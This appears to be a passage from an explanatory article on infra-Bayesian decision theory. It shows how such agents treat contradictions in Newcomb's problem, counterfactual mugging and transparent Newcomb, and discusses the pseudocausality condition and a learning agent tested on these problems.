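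*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this to Newcomb's problem. The agent doesn't know which policy Omega predicted, so it considers every possibility. Omega is never wrong, so any case where the agent acts differently from the prediction is a contradiction and counts as a loss of 0. Otherwise, ending up with $1,000,000 is a loss of 0, and ending up with $1,000 is a loss of 1.

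| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes one box. The method also gives the best policy in *counterfactual mugging*, where a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they see heads, but the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

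One can object that treating contradictions as harmless builds in the desired answer. But the rule is the same for every problem, and it gives a learning agent something definite to calculate, whereas FDT depends on logical counterfactuals that nobody has fully defined. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems with few outcomes. The agent learned to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In a separate test, where it had no basis for assigning probabilities to some features of its environment, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents.

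The theoretical guarantee covers problems that an agent faces repeatedly. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the policy that is best by the infra-Bayesian calculation becomes the best policy for the original problem. "Best" means best when Omega predicts the policy the agent actually follows, so the agent doesn't have to outdo other agents on a problem built from its own program.

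The guarantee requires a condition called *pseudocausality*, which excludes any problem in which a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise for someone following the bad policy. It excludes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if Omega is a perfect predictor. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full always finds it empty, so she never faces the choice she would get wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent expects the large box to be empty whatever its policy, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

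A defender can say that no learning agent should succeed here. An agent who sees something that her hypothesis ruled out should abandon the hypothesis, not keep following the plan she based on it. That is reasonable advice for a learner, but an agent who takes it fails in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares count among FDT's successes.

The difficulty disappears if Omega makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it fills the large box 1% of the time even for agents who it predicts would take both. An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind whenever the box is full then contradicts that prediction each time Omega makes this mistake. If Omega makes the same prediction in every round, the weight of the pessimistic possibility that it predicts taking both falls by 1% per round, to about 5% after 300 rounds. Neither policy comes out ahead over a single round, but leaving the $1,000 behind does over many rounds,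 and the agent learns to do so.
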